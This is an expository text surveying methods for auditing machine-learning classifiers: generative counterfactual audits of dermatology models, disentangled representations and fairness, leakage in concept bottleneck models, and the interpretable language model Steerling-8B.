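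They improved Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration, which DISSECT also builds on. For each classifier, they trained one generator on images taken through a dermatoscope, a magnifying instrument for examining skin, and another on ordinary clinical photographs. Each generator turned a picture into two versions, one that the classifier rated as benign and one that it rated as malignant. One improvement stopped the generator from making changes that didn't affect the classifier's answer.

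Two dermatologists then independently examined the pairs in random order, without knowing which classifier or answer each picture belonged to. They said which picture looked more like melanoma and described the differences in their own words. Because DeGrave and colleagues gave them no fixed list of attributes, the audit could find one that nobody had thought of in advance. This is an advantage over a labelled code, which has no separate part for an attribute that nobody has named.

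For every classifier, the most common difference the dermatologists recorded was a darker lesion, which they noted in most pairs. Four of the classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. The fifth, ModelDerm, treated it as a sign of a benign lesion in dermatoscope images, which were missing from its training data. The skin around the lesion also affected the classifiers' outputs. Hair usually pushed them towards benign in dermatoscope images, while the effect of brown spots varied between classifiers. The journal version, *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers by leveraging generative AI* (2023), gives background skin texture and colour balance as examples of undesirable influences.

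DeGrave and colleagues tested one finding directly. The dermatologists had noticed that DeepDerm, an academic classifier, rated pinker images as more benign, while Scanoma, one of the apps, rated them as more malignant. The researchers shifted the colour of all 20,260 dermatoscope images with an ordinary image-processing formula and ran the classifiers again. The outputs moved in the directions the dermatologists had noticed, and DeepDerm's score fell by up to 0.17. This is strong evidence that colour balance influences these classifiers, because the test used real images and changed only their colour.

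The researchers couldn't check most of the other attributes this way, because no existing technique could reliably add, for example, an irregular pigment pattern to a lesion without changing something else. The number of pairs in which the dermatologists noticed a difference in an attribute is also a poor measure of that attribute's effect on the classifier. That number depends on how common the attribute is, how easily the generator can change it and how easily a person can see it.

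The audit did not establish whether the classifiers used skin tone, its most serious question about bias. In clinical photographs, darker background skin was the second most common difference, and it appeared with malignant answers. The generator may have changed the person's skin tone, the lighting or both. If skin tone is responsible, the classifiers may give more false alarms for people with dark skin. If lighting is responsible, these people may still get worse results, because manufacturers have often tuned cameras for light skin.

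People can also name only what they recognise. DeGrave and colleagues acknowledge that their method could miss an odd pattern of pixels that influences a classifier but doesn't look like anything to a dermatologist.

### Tracing a prediction through an unlabelled code

In *Improving Explainability of Disentangled Representations using Multipath-Attribution Mappings*, Klein, Carvalho and colleagues (2023) build the separated code into the classifier. They train a variational autoencoder without labels, freeze its encoder, and train a small network to make predictions from the encoder's ten-number code. People find out what a number stands for by changing it and looking at the decoded picture.

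Klein and colleagues then calculate attributions, which are scores for how much one quantity contributed to another, along three paths. The first goes from the pixels to the prediction and shows which parts of the picture contributed to it. The second goes from the code to the prediction and shows which numbers the classifier used. The third goes from the pixels to each number in the code and helps a person check, for example, whether a number that seems to represent thickness depends on all parts of a handwritten digit.

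Klein and colleagues' clearest test used three handwritten digits, each of which always had its own colour in the training data, so a classifier could recognise them by colour alone. A map of important pixels couldn't show whether it did, because the shape and the colour occupy the same pixels. The second path showed that the prediction depended almost entirely on the seventh number in the code. Changing that number changed the colour of the decoded picture, which showed that the classifier was relying on colour.

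The seventh number also contained the shape of the digit. Colour and shape always occurred together in the data, so nothing in training pushed the encoder to separate them. The test is therefore good evidence that a person can spot a shortcut in a partly mixed code, but it doesn't show that a person can use such a code to measure the separate effects of colour and shape. When Klein and colleagues added digits in other colours to the training data, the code represented more of the other factors, and the classifier used them and became more accurate on new combinations.

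In another test, an ordinary pixel map suggested that a classifier of eye scans was using the images' trimmed edges. These edges can identify a patient, which would make them a misleading clue to the disease. In the scan that Klein and colleagues present, the second path showed that the classifier relied mainly on the brightness and curvature of a layer of the retina, while another number in the code stored most of the trimming. They conclude that the pixel map was a false alarm. One scan is weak evidence for that, particularly since a second number also stored some of the trimming along with many other properties.

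This method has two large drawbacks. The code is short and the decoder produces blurry pictures, so small details can disappear. In a set of chest X-rays, the code missed small printed marks that other classifiers were known to have used as shortcuts for detecting COVID-19. Accuracy can also fall too far for the explanation to be worth it in a hospital. With about 2% of the eye scans labelled, the classifier on the frozen code achieved a balanced accuracy (the average accuracy across the diseases and healthy eyes) of 59.7%, which fell to 54.8% when Klein and colleagues strengthened the separation penalty. The same pretrained encoder reached 82.8% when they trained it further on the task.

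### Whether a separated code makes predictions fairer

Locatello, Abbati and colleagues asked in *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* (2019) whether separation could reduce bias when the sensitive attribute is unlabeled. They used the codes from the 12,600 encoders in the earlier study of training without labels to predict one factor of a picture, the target. A second factor served as the sensitive attribute. The two factors were independent, so a predictor that used only the target would treat every group alike.

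They defined fairness as demographic parity, which means that every group gets each answer equally often. Their measure of unfairness compares the predictions for each sensitive group with the predictions overall:

$$\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} TV\bigl(p(\hat{y}),\, p(\hat{y} \mid s)\bigr).$$

Here $S$ is the set of groups, $\hat{y}$ is the prediction, and $TV$ is total variation, a distance between two sets of probabilities. For a yes-or-no decision, $TV$ is the difference in the probability of a yes. If equal numbers of men and women apply to a bank, and it approves 80% of the men and 60% of the women, the overall rate is 70%. Each group's rate differs from that by 10 percentage points, so the unfairness is 0.1.

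Independence between the target and the sensitive factor doesn't guarantee fair predictions, because the observation may mix the two. *On the Fairness of Disentangled Representations* proves this with an observation $x = \min(y, s)$, where $y$ is the target, $s$ is the sensitive factor, and each is 0 or 1. For example, suppose half of all men and half of all women pay their bills reliably, but women's bills are in their husbands' names. A bank's records then show reliable payment only for reliable men. If there are equal numbers of men and women, a quarter of applicants have a good record, and all of them are reliable. Among the other three quarters, one in three is reliable.

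The best possible predictor gives people with a good record a probability of 1 and everyone else a probability of ⅓. If it predicts yes with those probabilities, it does so for two thirds of men and one third of women, although both groups are equally reliable. Its unfairness is about 0.17. No separated code can repair this, because the records don't distinguish reliable women from unreliable ones. Locatello and colleagues accept that better representations may not help in such cases.

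When the input contains enough information, separation can help. Suppose one part of the code depends only on the target, another depends only on the sensitive factor, and the target and the factor are independent. The second part is then useless for predicting the target, so the best predictor does not use it.

The experiments used every pair of factors as target and sensitive attribute, which required more than 90,000 predictors. On five of the seven datasets, unfairness reached 0.15 to 0.25 for some codes, even though the target and the sensitive factor were independent. Higher scores on five of the six measures of separation were consistently associated with less unfairness, and the association was strongest for the disentanglement score of Eastwood and Williams.

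Separated codes tended to give more accurate predictions, and a more accurate predictor might be fairer simply because it makes fewer mistakes. Locatello and colleagues therefore compared each code with the five closest to it in accuracy. Better separation still tended to go with greater fairness, but the association was weaker. On the SmallNORB dataset, it did not hold for four of the six measures of separation, including the one by Eastwood and Williams.

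Locatello and colleagues also tested whether choosing a predictor by accuracy tends to give a fairer one. In each trial, they picked the most accurate predictor from a set trained on different codes and compared it with a randomly chosen one. The more accurate predictor was fairer in 84.2% of trials. This shortcut is useful when the sensitive attribute is unlabeled, because measuring accuracy requires labels only for the target. But it doesn't always work, and they warn that the result could be different for another collection of encoders.

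The results are encouraging, but the separation score is not a test for discrimination. The study averaged unfairness over many pairs of factors, so a code with low average unfairness could still produce unfair predictions for one sensitive attribute. Training also doesn't directly penalize a predictor for using the sensitive part of the code. The predictor may pick up a chance pattern there, or use traces of the sensitive factor that remain in other parts.

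A greater difficulty for a bank is that sex and repayment may be correlated, a case the study deliberately leaves out. In the earlier example, where 80% of men and 60% of women repay, a predictor using only a perfectly separated repayment part could be correct for every applicant, but its unfairness would still be 0.1. To equalise the approval rates, the bank would have to use sex in its decisions or accept less accurate predictions.

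## Routing a decision through named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a list of named variables, called concepts, and then computes its decision from those estimates alone. This structure guarantees Mediation, so an auditor doesn't have to check whether the decision went through the named variables. The Meaning premise is harder to establish, because an estimate can carry more information than its name suggests.

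### From input to concepts to decision

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues set out the design in *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) and tested it on two tasks. The first was to grade osteoarthritis on a four-level scale from 36,369 knee X-rays, and its concepts were ten signs that doctors can use to grade the disease. The second was to identify 200 species of bird from photographs, and its concepts were 112 yes-or-no properties, such as having red wings.

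An encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into concept estimates $\hat{c} = g(x)$. A second network $f$, called the head, turns the estimates into a prediction $\hat{y} = f(\hat{c})$. The concept loss $L_c$ compares the estimates with the labelled concepts $c$, and the task loss $L_y$ compares the prediction with the true answer $y$. There are three ways to combine the two losses:

- Independent training fits the encoder to the concept labels and the head to the true concepts, and connects them only afterwards.
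- Sequential training fits the encoder first, then fits the head to the encoder's estimates.
- Joint training fits both at once, to minimise $\lambda L_c + L_y$.

With independent training, the head isn't trained on the encoder's estimates, so it can't learn to use anything in them except the concepts. With sequential training, it can learn to use other information in the estimates. Joint training goes further, because the encoder also changes in whatever way improves the head's predictions. At $\lambda = 0$ the concept labels have no effect, and the model is an ordinary network with misleading names on one of its layers. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021), set $\lambda$ to 0.01 for the birds and 1 for the X-rays, and warn that their results depend heavily on this choice.

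Koh and colleagues report that bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary networks on both tasks, and that they estimated the concepts better than linear models fitted to an ordinary network's internal representation. But the bird task is unusually easy, because every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, even if the bird's wings are out of sight, and each species has its own combination of concepts. A network can therefore score well on the concepts by recognising the species first and then filling in its usual properties, the reverse of the intended order. The knee labels describe each X-ray separately, so a network can't use this shortcut there.

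A bottleneck also allows corrections. If the network has missed a bone spur, a doctor can enter the right value and the head will recompute the grade. Many models store each concept as log-odds, so a certain "yes" would be infinite. In practice, people substitute the 95th percentile of the network's own values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Koh and colleagues found that corrections worked poorly in models trained with a small $\lambda$.

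### Turning the axes of an ordinary network

Concept whitening requires a smaller change to an existing network. *Concept Whitening for Interpretable Image Recognition* (Chen, Bei and Rudin, 2020) replaces one batch-normalisation layer, a standard step that rescales each number in a layer separately. The replacement module whitens the layer's codes, making the numbers uncorrelated and equally variable. A whitened code stays whitened when rotated, so training can choose the rotation that aligns one axis with pictures of beds and another with pictures of lamps. The same freedom to rotate makes separation impossible without labels, but here labelled examples determine which rotation to use.

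The altered networks recognised images about as accurately as the originals. To see what an axis had learned, Chen and colleagues displayed the pictures that activated it most strongly.

Whitening doesn't establish Mediation, because later layers also receive the unlabelled axes. Its axes are uncorrelated, so they can't exactly match correlated concepts such as "ocean" and "blue".

### A score that holds more than its name

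Suppose a loan is safe if the applicant has either a steady income or a guarantor. Half of all applicants have a steady income and half have a guarantor, independently of each other. A jointly trained bottleneck gives these income scores:

| Steady income | Guarantor | Safe loan | Income score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.1 |
| No | Yes | Yes | 0.4 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.9 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.9 |

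If scores above 0.5 mean "yes", the income score is right for every applicant. But the head can also get every decision right by approving everyone with an income score above 0.25, without using the guarantor score. The income score then encodes the decision as well as the yes-or-no answer about income.

This misleads anyone who intervenes. An auditor confirms that the applicant in the second row has no steady income and sets her steady-income score to 0. The head then outputs a refusal, although she still has a guarantor. The accurate edit has made a correct decision wrong, and the auditor concludes that the decision depended on her income when it depended on her guarantor.

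In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) trained networks on an "either or" task like this one. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the scores for the first concept followed the answer to the task more closely than they followed the concept.

Rounding every score to 0 or 1 would remove the difference between 0.1 and 0.4. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, credit Mahinpei and colleagues (2021) with showing that leakage still occurs in rounded scores, though more weakly than in continuous ones. The network's errors could be one source of this leakage. If it wrongly reports a steady income mainly for people with guarantors, even a yes-or-no answer about income reveals something about whether a person has a guarantor.

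### Measuring leakage

Ordinary accuracy can't detect this problem, since the income score in the example is always on the correct side of 0.5. Parisini and colleagues instead compare how much the score reveals about the answer with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(y; \hat{c}_i) - I(y; c_i)\}}{H(y)}.$$

Here CTL stands for concepts-task leakage, $I$ is mutual information, and $H(y)$ is the entropy of the answer, or how uncertain it is before anyone looks at the score. In the loan example, three quarters of loans are safe, so $H(y)$ is 0.811 bits. Knowing whether someone has a steady income removes 0.311 bits, or 38% of the uncertainty. The income score removes all of it, so its CTL is 0.62.

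A companion metric, interconcept leakage, measures how much better two scores predict each other than the true concepts predict each other. In the example, income and guarantor are independent, but an income score of 0.4 always means that there is a guarantor. If the guarantor score is 0 or 1, the interconcept leakage between the two scores is 0.41.

Makonnen and colleagues measure something different:

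$$I(y; \hat{c} \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat{c}, c).$$

Leakage is the information that concept scores provide about the answer beyond what the true concepts provide. Researchers estimate it by comparing a classifier trained on the true concepts alone with one trained on both the concepts and the scores. In artificial data with controlled amounts of leakage, the estimates nearly always changed in the same direction as the leakage. A few estimates were negative, although true leakage cannot be.

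For the loan example this measure is zero, because income and guarantor together determine whether a loan is safe. Yet the income score alone reveals the whole answer. Makonnen and colleagues' measure can reveal that a decision used information missing from the list of concepts. CTL can also reveal that one named concept's score carries information that belongs to another. An auditor needs to know about both problems, but neither measure would detect a trace of the applicant's sex that is unrelated to repayment.

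Parisini and colleagues tested whether their measures predict what happens when people correct concepts. They calculated a shortfall, which is the accuracy of a head trained on the true concepts minus the accuracy of the finished model after someone has corrected every concept. On pictures of simple three-dimensional shapes, two models were perfectly accurate on the concepts and the task, but one had no shortfall and the other had a shortfall of 67 percentage points. Across eight datasets, the correlation between CTL and the shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84. It was 0.72 for the birds and 0.49 for a set of skin lesions. The correlations for interconcept leakage were similar but usually somewhat weaker. Those for an older measure, which trains small networks to predict each true concept from the other concepts' scores, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. CTL is a useful warning sign, but on real images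 it leaves much of the shortfall unexplained.

Leakage had several causes in the experiments. It was highest when the weight on the concept loss, $\lambda$, was small. It fell as $\lambda$ rose, but never to zero, and the models began to learn the task badly once $\lambda$ exceeded about 10. Removing concepts from the list increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear head increased it in seven of nine comparisons where the right answer was not a linear function of the concepts.

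A linear head is the easiest kind to read, but its simplicity can make the concept scores less reliable. An imaginary bank's model might add up named concepts, including debt and income, with fixed weights. If high debt is only a danger for people with low incomes, no set of weights expresses the rule correctly, and training the concepts and the head jointly may distort the debt score to compensate.

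Richer codes for each concept also leave more room for leakage. The popular concept embedding model represents each concept with a pair of vectors, one for "present" and one for "absent", and passes a mixture of the two to the head. Parisini and colleagues cite an earlier result in which this design identified birds about equally well after researchers removed up to 90% of the concepts, so the named concepts can't have contributed much to that accuracy. More concept supervision made each concept's vectors better at predicting that concept, but also better at predicting the others.

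### Adding a real constraint

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from the standard objective. Training rewards the part $z_j$ of the code for predicting concept $c_j$, but doesn't penalise it for holding anything else. In the worst case, $z_j$ could contain the whole input. Their model, the minimal concept bottleneck, adds a penalty to the usual two goals:

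$$\max\ \log q(y \mid z) + \beta \sum_j \log q(c_j \mid z_j) - \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\bigl(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\bigr).$$

The first two terms reward accuracy on the task and the concepts. The third compares two distributions of $z_j$, one based on the whole input and one based only on the true concept. $D_{KL}$ is zero when the two distributions are identical, which means the input adds nothing to $z_j$ beyond the concept. The weight $\gamma$ sets how strict the constraint is.

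In the experiments, each distribution is a bell curve with a variance of 1, and the one based on the concept is centred at 3 for "yes" and −3 for "no". The penalty is then half the squared distance between the two centres. If the income scores in the loan example were stored as log-odds, 0.1 would become −2.2 and 0.4 would become −0.4, with penalties of 0.32 and 3.37. Training therefore pushes the scores of both applicants without a steady income towards −3, whether or not they have a guarantor, and random noise hides any small difference that remains.

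In their tests, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately left some relevant properties off the list of concepts. They then measured how much the code reduced uncertainty about those properties, beyond the reduction from the listed concepts. The table compares a standard bottleneck with the strictest version of their bottleneck.

| Dataset | Unlisted information, standard (%) | Unlisted information, constrained (%) | Task accuracy, standard (%) | Task accuracy, constrained (%) |
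|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (simple objects) | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (simple objects) | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The first two rows are the strongest evidence that the standard design can mislead. A standard bottleneck recognised nearly every object, although the listed concepts alone support only about 25% to 30% accuracy. Anyone who read the concept scores as the reasons for its answers would have been wrong about most of those answers. The standard models even kept information irrelevant to the task, such as the orientation of the Shapes3D scenes, while the constrained ones removed it completely.

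The evidence from photographs is weaker. The constraint barely reduced the unlisted information on CIFAR-10 and removed only a little over a third of it on the bird photographs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that complete removal is hard in varied images. Concept accuracy hardly changed (96.3% for the standard bottleneck on birds and 95.8% for the strictest constrained model), so the method does not seem to remove the concepts along with the unlisted information.

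Corrections also became more reliable. Correcting many concepts in standard bottlenecks sometimes raised the error. Constrained models with a low or medium $\gamma$ gave the best results overall, as long as some concepts remained uncorrected. On the animal data, where every model had leaked little, the methods performed about equally.

### The case for letting information through

A constrained bottleneck is limited by its list of concepts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that real lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model without leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. For example, if the list omits scales, a network can't reliably recognise reptiles from the concepts it has.

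He proposes that leakage is benign if the code splits into parts that people can set, one for each concept, and a remainder $R$, and if two conditions hold. The first, sufficiency, is

$$I(Y; R \mid C) \approx I(Y; X \mid C).$$

The first requirement is that the remainder contains everything in the input $X$ that is relevant to the answer $Y$ and missing from the concepts $C$. The second, localisation, is that each concept's information about the answer is in the part that people change when they correct that concept. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the task error after every concept estimate is replaced with its true value.

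Espinosa Zarlenga tested this on the birds with only 22 of the 112 concepts. A strict bottleneck, trained independently, identified 47.6% of the birds. A hybrid model, which passed 500 unnamed numbers to the head along with the concepts, identified 73.3%. The two models estimated the concepts almost equally well, and the hybrid became more accurate when people corrected those estimates. Both heads were linear, so he compared their weights. For each species, an average of 4.3 of the strict model's five most important concepts were also among the hybrid's top five inputs. Two strict models trained with different random seeds shared 4.5, while a hybrid trained without the extra loss shared only 2.0 with the strict model.

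These results refute the claim that leakage always makes corrections useless, but they are a less convincing defence of the hybrid's explanations. The comparison covers only the five largest weights, and 500 smaller contributions can together outweigh five large ones. The gap in accuracy also means that the hybrid was right and the strict model wrong on at least a quarter of the photographs. Most of those correct answers probably depend on the extra numbers, whose meaning is unknown.

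Espinosa Zarlenga objects that critics call leaky models uninterpretable without defining the term, so no experiment could prove them wrong. An audit can supply a definition through Meaning, which requires each part to hold what its label says and nothing more. An auditor can test this by training a classifier to predict, say, the applicant's sex from the income score. A hybrid model might pass, because it can carry the missing information outside the named concepts, but then Mediation holds only in part, since a second path runs from the input to the decision. In a concept embedding model, the extra information is inside the concepts' own vectors, so Meaning fails.

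He also argues that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions when its list of concepts is incomplete. That seems to confuse the prediction with the truth. A strict model's prediction follows entirely from its concept scores, even when it is wrong, but the scores then fail to explain the actual species. A bank has to choose between a less accurate decision with complete reasons and a more accurate one with partial reasons. If it chooses the second, a hybrid with a linear head at least lets an auditor calculate how much the unnamed numbers contributed to each decision.

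### Correcting some concepts but not others

A doctor or auditor will rarely check every concept. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, studied what happens when people correct only a few concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga co-wrote the paper, and its results limit his earlier claim.

Suppose a bank should lend up to $10,000 to applicants with a steady income and nothing to the rest. Its network misreads 2% of applicants, all self-employed, as having no steady income. During training, the network learned to use one of the unnamed numbers to add $10,000 for these people, so everyone gets the right limit. A clerk now corrects the income concept for one of them. The head adds $10,000 for the steady income, the unnamed number still adds another $10,000, and the limit becomes $20,000.

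This model comes very close to meeting both conditions for benign leakage. The true concept completely determines the limit, so the remainder adds no information and sufficiency holds exactly. The income score provides about 98% of the information that the true concept does, so localisation nearly holds. Larger loans would make the mistake larger without changing the information. Verghese and colleagues use a different construction to prove the general point that correcting a concept can do arbitrarily large harm, even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

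They then trained hybrid models on 80 different sets of 50 bird concepts and corrected the concepts of each model in 512 random orders. They counted an order as harmful if the average task loss at any stage exceeded the loss before the first correction. Espinosa Zarlenga's extra loss made it safe, on average, to correct all 50 concepts, but 91.2% of the orders were still harmful at some stage.

To reduce this, Verghese and colleagues added a penalty for every single correction that makes the prediction worse:

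$$L_{\text{mono}} = \mathbb{E}\,\bigl[\,\ell_{S \cup \{i\}} - \ell_S\,\bigr]_+.$$

Here $\ell_S$ is the task loss after someone has corrected the concepts in the set $S$, and $i$ is the next concept to correct. The bracket counts increases in the loss and ignores decreases. With this penalty, the share of harmful orders fell to 51.4%, and accuracy stayed at about 78%.

The share of harmful orders overstates the problem, because an order counts as harmful even if it raises the average loss only slightly. The largest increase along an order averaged 0.0054 before the new penalty and 0.0004 after it. Without either extra loss term, correcting all 50 concepts had raised the loss by 0.0198. But an average over thousands of birds can hide serious errors on a few, like the one made for the self-employed applicant. Harm was also greater when the 50 concepts explained less of the task, which is the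 situation hybrids are meant for.

An auditor may want to know whether an applicant's result would have been different if she had been a man. Changing only the gender concept may give the head a combination of values that was absent from its training data. Verghese and colleagues entered only true values, so their results don't show that the answer would be reliable when an auditor deliberately enters a false one.

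*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) describes a network in which correcting a concept also changes the unnamed numbers. The network learns how the concepts and the unnamed numbers vary together, as a joint normal distribution. When someone corrects a concept, the network updates everything correlated with it. For example, if a concept and an unnamed number both have a variance of 1 and their correlation is −0.5, raising the concept by 2 lowers the expected value of the unnamed number by 1. The self-employed applicant needed an adjustment in this direction. Marcou and colleagues report that the network is more accurate than competing designs when the list of concepts is incomplete, and that corrections remain effective.

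However, the update changes what an auditor's test measures. Changing the applicant's sex would also shift every unnamed number that tends to vary with sex, so the test would measure something closer to the indirect influence that Marx and colleagues measure with a decoder. Their decoder produces altered features that the auditor can inspect, while a shift in unnamed numbers doesn't show which proxy affected the decision.

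### Whether the name means the same to everyone

All these measures compare a concept score with the labels in the training data, so even a score without leakage can mislead a person who understands the word differently. Suppose the bank's clerks labelled an income as steady only if the applicant had payslips, but the auditor would also count a pension. A score that perfectly reproduced the clerks' labels would mark a pensioner as having no steady income. The auditor would think the network had made a mistake, when in fact the auditor and the clerks disagree about what counts as steady. The bird labels have a similar problem, since "red wings" means that the bird belongs to a species with red wings.

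A network can also get the right answer from the wrong evidence. Margeloiu and colleagues studied this using maps of influential pixels. As Espinosa Zarlenga summarises their findings, high accuracy on a concept doesn't show that the network relied only on that concept's features. A network that infers wing colour from the beak will score wing colour correctly for ordinary birds but incorrectly for an unusual one.

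Disentanglement scores are only partly useful because they don't measure information about unnamed properties. Almudévar and colleagues tested how closely different scores tracked this information in their models. Across five datasets, the rank correlations ranged in strength from 0.43 to 0.99 for disentanglement and from 0.71 to 0.95 for a measure of overall similarity between the code and the concept labels. The researchers suggest using such measures to choose $\gamma$ when the unnamed properties have no labels.

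An auditor who suspects a mismatch can label a sample of applications by their own understanding of "steady income". Among applicants with the same label, a sound income score should not help predict the bank's decision. If it does, the score may be leaking other information, the network may have misread some applications, or the bank and the auditor may mean different things by "steady income". The auditor can't determine which from this test alone, and would still have to read the applications where the score and the label disagree.

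## Building named concepts into a language model

Koh and colleagues' bird model had 112 named concepts, all chosen for one task. A language model that writes about tax law, cookery and chess would need thousands, too many for people to label by hand in a trillion words of text. Guide Labs, the company that Adebayo heads, automated the labelling for Steerling-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes the method and its results. Guide Labs built the model, chose the tests and took the measurements, so every figure for Steerling-8B below is the developer's own.

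### From documents to 33,000 concepts

Guide Labs cut 6.6 million documents, including web pages, academic papers and code, into 44 million chunks, most of them a few sentences long. Mistral-Small, another company's language model, wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, which gave about 14 million different tags. A program sorted the tags into 80,000 groups by meaning, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would fall into the same group. Guide Labs discarded about 17,000 groups whose tags didn't belong together. Mistral-Small named the remaining groups, and several rounds of merging removed near-duplicates. The resulting library has 33,732 concepts, including short added lists for tone, references to demographic groups and safety-related categories.

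A much smaller network, the annotator, learned to predict these concepts from 2.3 million of the chunks. It then labelled the training corpus of 11 billion chunks, or about 1.5 trillion tokens (words or parts of words).

The annotator's labels match the texts only loosely. Mistral-Small rated them on a scale from 1 (absent) to 5 (central to the text), where 2 means a tangential connection and 3 a moderate one. The average was 2.94, compared with 3.50 for concepts taken directly from the tags. Mistral-Small had written those tags itself, so its ratings may be too high, although people who rated small samples of the tags and concepts gave scores about 0.4 points higher. The model would therefore learn a concept called "missed payments" partly from texts that mention missed payments only in passing.

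Madsen and colleagues also tested whether people recognise the concepts. For each concept $c$ they listed the words $w$ with the highest lift,

$$\text{lift}(w, c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)}.$$

A word that makes up 1% of the text about a concept and 0.01% of all text has a lift of 100. Nine people tried to name 100 concepts from these word lists alone. They rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of their responses, as borderline in 27% and as incoherent in 17%.

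Eight people then scored competing names for 34 of the concepts, without knowing where each name came from. Mistral-Small's names averaged 3.98 out of 5, and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from similar concepts averaged 2.72 or 2.08, depending on how the researchers had picked them, so the raters weren't accepting every plausible name. This is good evidence that the names fit the words. But the study tested the library, not the variables that Steerling-8B learned from it, so it supports Naming more than Meaning.

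A library this large could well include a concept for parental leave, which no part of the invented bank's code represented. It still has gaps that matter to an auditor. Its contents reflect the training documents, and 38% of its concepts are about science. Its 38 demographic labels cover references to groups, but a letter can reveal that its writer is a woman without referring to women.

### The concept module

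Steerling-8B is a transformer, the usual kind of network for language models. For each position in a text, its layers produce a code $h$ of 4,096 numbers. In an ordinary model, an output layer turns this code directly into a score for every token in the vocabulary. Steerling-8B first splits the code into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon.$$

- The known part $\hat{k}$ is a sum over the named concepts. Each concept has an activation between 0 and 1, which says how strongly it is present, and a learned direction in the code.
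- The unknown part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over about 101,000 further concepts, which the model learns without labels.
- The residual $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains.

The finished model uses at most 32 known and 128 unknown concepts at each position.

Because the residual is the remainder, the equation holds whatever the concepts mean. Anyone could split an ordinary network's code in this way, even with random directions, and the parts would still add up exactly. The split is useful only if training makes the known part large and its names accurate. Madsen and colleagues use four losses for this:

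- The language loss measures how well the model fills in hidden tokens. Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model, which learns to restore tokens that training has masked, several at a time.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with the annotator's labels.
- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown part to match what is left of $h$ after subtracting the concepts that the annotator labelled, which shrinks the residual.
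- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts.

The annotator labels whole chunks, while activations belong to single tokens. The concept loss therefore uses the probability that a concept appears at least once in the chunk. If "missed payments" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 at three tokens, that probability is

$$1 - (0.9 \times 0.8 \times 0.3) = 0.784.$$

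One high activation is enough to satisfy a label, so the labels don't determine which token should carry the concept. If the annotator missed a concept, it counts as absent, and the model learns to repeat the omission.

Despite its name, the independence loss measures only linear relationships, so it would miss a trace like the one in the earlier glasses code, where two numbers revealed the attribute only when multiplied. It also doesn't separate named concepts from each other. If "steady job" carries some information about parental leave, only the concept loss works against it.

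To limit leakage, training replaced the model's own known activations with the annotator's labels before they reached the output layer, every time at first and half the time later. A final stage of training on another 150 billion tokens phased out the replacement, because nobody supplies labels when the model is in use.

### Splitting one word's score

Suppose the bank gives such a model the applicant's letter and asks for a recommendation. The next word will be "refuse" or "approve". The output layer has a list of weights $W_y$ for each word $y$, and the word's score is

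$$\ell_y = \sum_i k_i\,(K_i \cdot W_y) + \sum_j u_j\,(U_j \cdot W_y) + \varepsilon \cdot W_y.$$

Here $k_i$ is the activation of a known concept and $K_i$ is its direction, while $u_j$ and $U_j$ are the activation and direction of an unknown concept. The product $K_i \cdot W_y$ measures how well the known concept's direction matches the word. All the values below are invented.

| | Activation | Match with "refuse" | Contribution to "refuse" | Match with "approve" | Contribution to "approve" |
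|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | 0.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Parental leave | 0.5 | 1.6 | 0.8 | −0.8 | −0.4 |
| Steady job | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.3 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| Unknown concepts | | | 0.5 | | 0.9 |
| Residual | | | 0.3 | | 0.8 |
| Score | | | 2.9 | | 1.8 |

If these are the only two words possible, the probability of "refuse" is

$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(2.9 - 1.8)}} \approx 0.75.$$

The auditor can now test how the decision would change without the parental leave concept. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes the simplest edit, which sets the concept's activation to 0. This lowers the score for "refuse" to 2.1 and raises the score for "approve" to 2.2, so the probability of "refuse" drops to 0.48 and approval becomes slightly more likely than refusal. The residual must keep its old value during the edit, because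 recalculating it as the remainder would restore the deleted contribution.

Steerling-8B's own suppression tool lowers only the scores of words that match the concept. Madsen and colleagues designed it this way because subtracting a concept for publishing had raised the scores of unrelated words such as "problem" and "breakpoints", which had a negative match with it. In the loan example, at the same strength, "refuse" would fall to 2.1 but "approve" would stay at 1.8, so "refuse" would still be more likely, at 57%. The tool also pushes the network away from the concept in earlier layers, with effects that can't be predicted from the table. This is a sensible way to stop a model from writing about something, but an auditor who wants to know whether parental leave changed the decision needs the plain subtraction.

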